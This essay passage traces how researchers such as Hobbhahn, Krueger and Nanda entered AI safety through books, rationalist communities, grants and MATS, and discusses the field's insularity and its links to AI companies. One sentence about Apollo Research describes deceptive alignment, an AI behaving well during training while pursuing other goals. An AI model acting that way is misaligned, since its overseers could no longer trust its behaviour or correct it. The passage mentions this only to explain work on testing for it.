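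Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey also suggests that character and upbringing mattered. When respondents named the most important influences on the good they could do, only 45 to 50% of their answers had a clear connection to effective altruism, rationalism or similar ideas. The rest included a supportive family and a naturally open mind.

But someone can be inclined towards a subject without ever working on it. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. At Harvard he met people who were. He calls meeting them "really counterfactual", because before then he had only a vague sense that he might want to do something.

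The importance of any one channel is also easy to misjudge when several were available. Nanda would probably have met effective altruism at Cambridge even if he had never opened HPMOR. He might also have entered the field without ESPR, or without his call with 80,000 Hours. Each of these looks dispensable on its own, but he would probably have gone into finance if he had encountered none of them.

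It is therefore much easier to tell whether someone would have come without a particular book than whether they would have come without the rationalist community. This is partly because the other routes into the field were not independent of that community. The Spectator describes Yudkowsky as a key thinker behind effective altruism and its founders, and he believes the paper clip story grew out of a misunderstanding of one of his ideas. Without his writing, the university groups and *Superintelligence* might have been different too.

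### Two other ways in

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*. He then studied for bachelor's degrees in computer science and cognitive science, followed by a master's and a doctorate in machine learning, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. He took the later degrees to prepare for AI safety work.

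He began that work in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant was $30,103 for nine months of research alongside his doctorate, according to ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He had worried about money and about giving up a stable career, and he told the grant-maker who collected Nanda's account that the grant meant "there was no excuse anymore". In early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS. While there, he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while pursuing other goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo to build them, and says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

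Hobbhahn's route began with a book by an Oxford philosopher, and his account mentions no rationalist blog, novel or meetup. By 2015, apparently, a new student could start without them. He still had some ties to the community. ARM Fund cites his posts on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, as evidence of a good track record. Like Soares nine years earlier, he got support partly because of what he had posted online. He also credits people he looked up to, who already took AI safety seriously and nudged him towards it. Without the early rationalists, someone could still have given him the same book, but he might have had nowhere to post and nobody to pay him.

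Krueger entered earlier, from academic machine learning. In 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and realised that the method might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He then went to Montreal. In a short statement for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he wrote that he got into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, especially existential risk.

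So Krueger was already worried when he entered academia, but he doesn't explain in either statement where the worry came from. He may have got it from a rationalist blog, which would make him another of the blogs' recruits who happened to choose a doctorate, or he may have worked it out for himself, which would show that a capable person could get there alone. His case is better evidence about the work he did afterwards. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, introduces him as having no alignment research agenda of his own and trying to help his seven doctoral students pursue theirs, whereas few of MIRI's recruits were in a position to train academics.

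### Sooner, and to different work

A channel can matter even to someone who would have entered eventually. Suppose that without it a person has a chance p of never entering, and would otherwise enter d years late. If a career in the field lasts L years, the channel adds on average

pL + (1 − p)d years of work.

Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without the workshop at between 10% and 50%. If we assume a 20-year career there, and a one-year delay in the case where she joined anyway, the workshop added an expected 2.9 years of work at MIRI on the low estimate and 10.5 on the high one. Even on the low estimate, about two-thirds of the gain comes from the chance that she would never have joined, which she was unsure about.

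A year of work in the field may also have been worth more early on, when the field was so small. Early arrivals built things that others later used. Acelas argues that when AI began to attract wide attention around 2022, the field already had a stock of arguments and a community ready to bring people in. Someone who would have joined in 2022 anyway might therefore have done a lot of good by joining in 2012.

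According to Rose, the people Open Philanthropy surveyed first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so.

How people enter the field can also affect what they work on, and not necessarily for the better. In 2013 Soares was studying mathematical logic for MIRI's research, while Krueger was learning deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Soares may have chosen well, but if he didn't, the blog brought him into the field early and led him to a less useful problem.

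### The people who were put off

Rose describes the 2020 survey as mainly data about success stories. It contains very little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under different conditions. Suppose 20 students read the same essay. Two become researchers, five find it so arrogant that they avoid the subject for good, and the others forget it. A later survey of researchers would include the two the essay helped but none of the five it drove away.

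Those who stayed can't be sure what they would otherwise have done either. The survey asked whether another event might have had a similar effect, which is very hard to answer. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had been inconsistent even about what did influence them. They had named an organisation, work or forum among their most important influences, but when they saw the full list, they ranked something they hadn't named above it. Respondents' guesses about what they would have done otherwise are presumably even less reliable.

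Even among people who stayed, rationalist organisations and works drew negative responses more often than the others did. Respondents more often disliked them, and more often felt that they had been a hindrance. To compare the 34 influences, Open Philanthropy set aside neutral answers and calculated

positive answers ÷ (positive answers + negative answers).

Many of the influences scored 100% for how respondents felt about them. The rationalist ones tended to score lower, though some did well.

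Yudkowsky's works were divisive, but they were also among the most helpful influences overall. Reports of actual harm were rare, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34. The survey had also invited criticism based only on gut feeling, so some of the complaints may have been mild. But a work that irritated people who went on to join the field probably put off others who never joined, much as the "California tech guys" put off Julia Wise for a time. Its effect on everyone who came across it could therefore be much worse than its score.

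### Recruits for the AI companies

The same writing may also have sped up the technology it warned about. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything a human mind can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

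Yudkowsky wants the development of such systems to stop, so this was not much of a compliment. Smoking Robot interprets it as Altman's retort to a critic, and Altman may have been partly teasing. He also didn't explain how Yudkowsky had affected the decision to found OpenAI.

The claim about DeepMind has more support. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted New York Times profile, reports that Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Demis Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess and got a second meeting the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which calls it DeepMind's first significant investment. The Breakdown gives the sum as $2.3 million and says Thiel's fund received nearly half the company in return.

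At that price DeepMind was worth about $5 million, and founders rarely accept such terms if they have better offers. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense". The introduction therefore probably mattered. But Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, which suggests he might have found another way to arrange one.

Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky had persuaded that AI was dangerous, also invested in DeepMind, though less than people sometimes assume. Responding to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

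AI companies also gained staff. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who admit, "somewhat sheepishly", that HPMOR inspired their choice of career. Some rationalists who joined these companies work on safety, as Nanda, Krakovna and Turner do at Google DeepMind, but others build the systems. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought their own movement had made mistakes, including encouraging a race by supporting the leading AGI companies.

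This objection should apply equally to both kinds of recruit. If bright young programmers would have come to AI safety without Yudkowsky, then ambitious founders would probably have pursued AGI without him too. It would be odd to give him full credit for Soares and no blame for OpenAI, or the reverse.

Some of his defenders accept that he influenced the companies but argue that this was for the best, because otherwise trading firms or technology giants with no interest in the danger might be leading the field. This argument depends on whether founders who have heard the warnings behave more carefully. Also, if the introduction to Thiel brought advanced AI forward by even a year, safety researchers lost a year to prepare for it.

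### A field that recruits its friends

Recruiting so heavily from one community may have made the field insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who work in the same few buildings and often live with or date each other, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field.

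Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. But a team that saves time this way will keep hiring people like its members, and it may miss what outsiders know. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research.

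*Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and repeats an argument by Gebru and Torres that the community's intellectual roots are connected to eugenics. Such a history of ideas may help explain why someone would stay away, but it can't explain why Krakovna went to a meetup in Boston.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone else was willing to work on the problem. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that shortly before OpenAI's founding, AI researchers either weren't thinking about the danger or felt threatened by the people who raised it and feared for their funding. The researchers and the people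 raising the danger mostly didn't talk to each other. If that is right, an insular field was probably the only kind that could have existed in 2010.

But some of the coldness came from the AI safety side. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an AI safety advocate recalls that from about 2015 to 2020 many advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival, and regrets not having objected sooner. Also in 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. The list doesn't include academics refusing to listen. The researchers said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

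The reply is also weaker now than it would have been in 2010. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Many strangers now want to join, though someone has to take the time to vet them.
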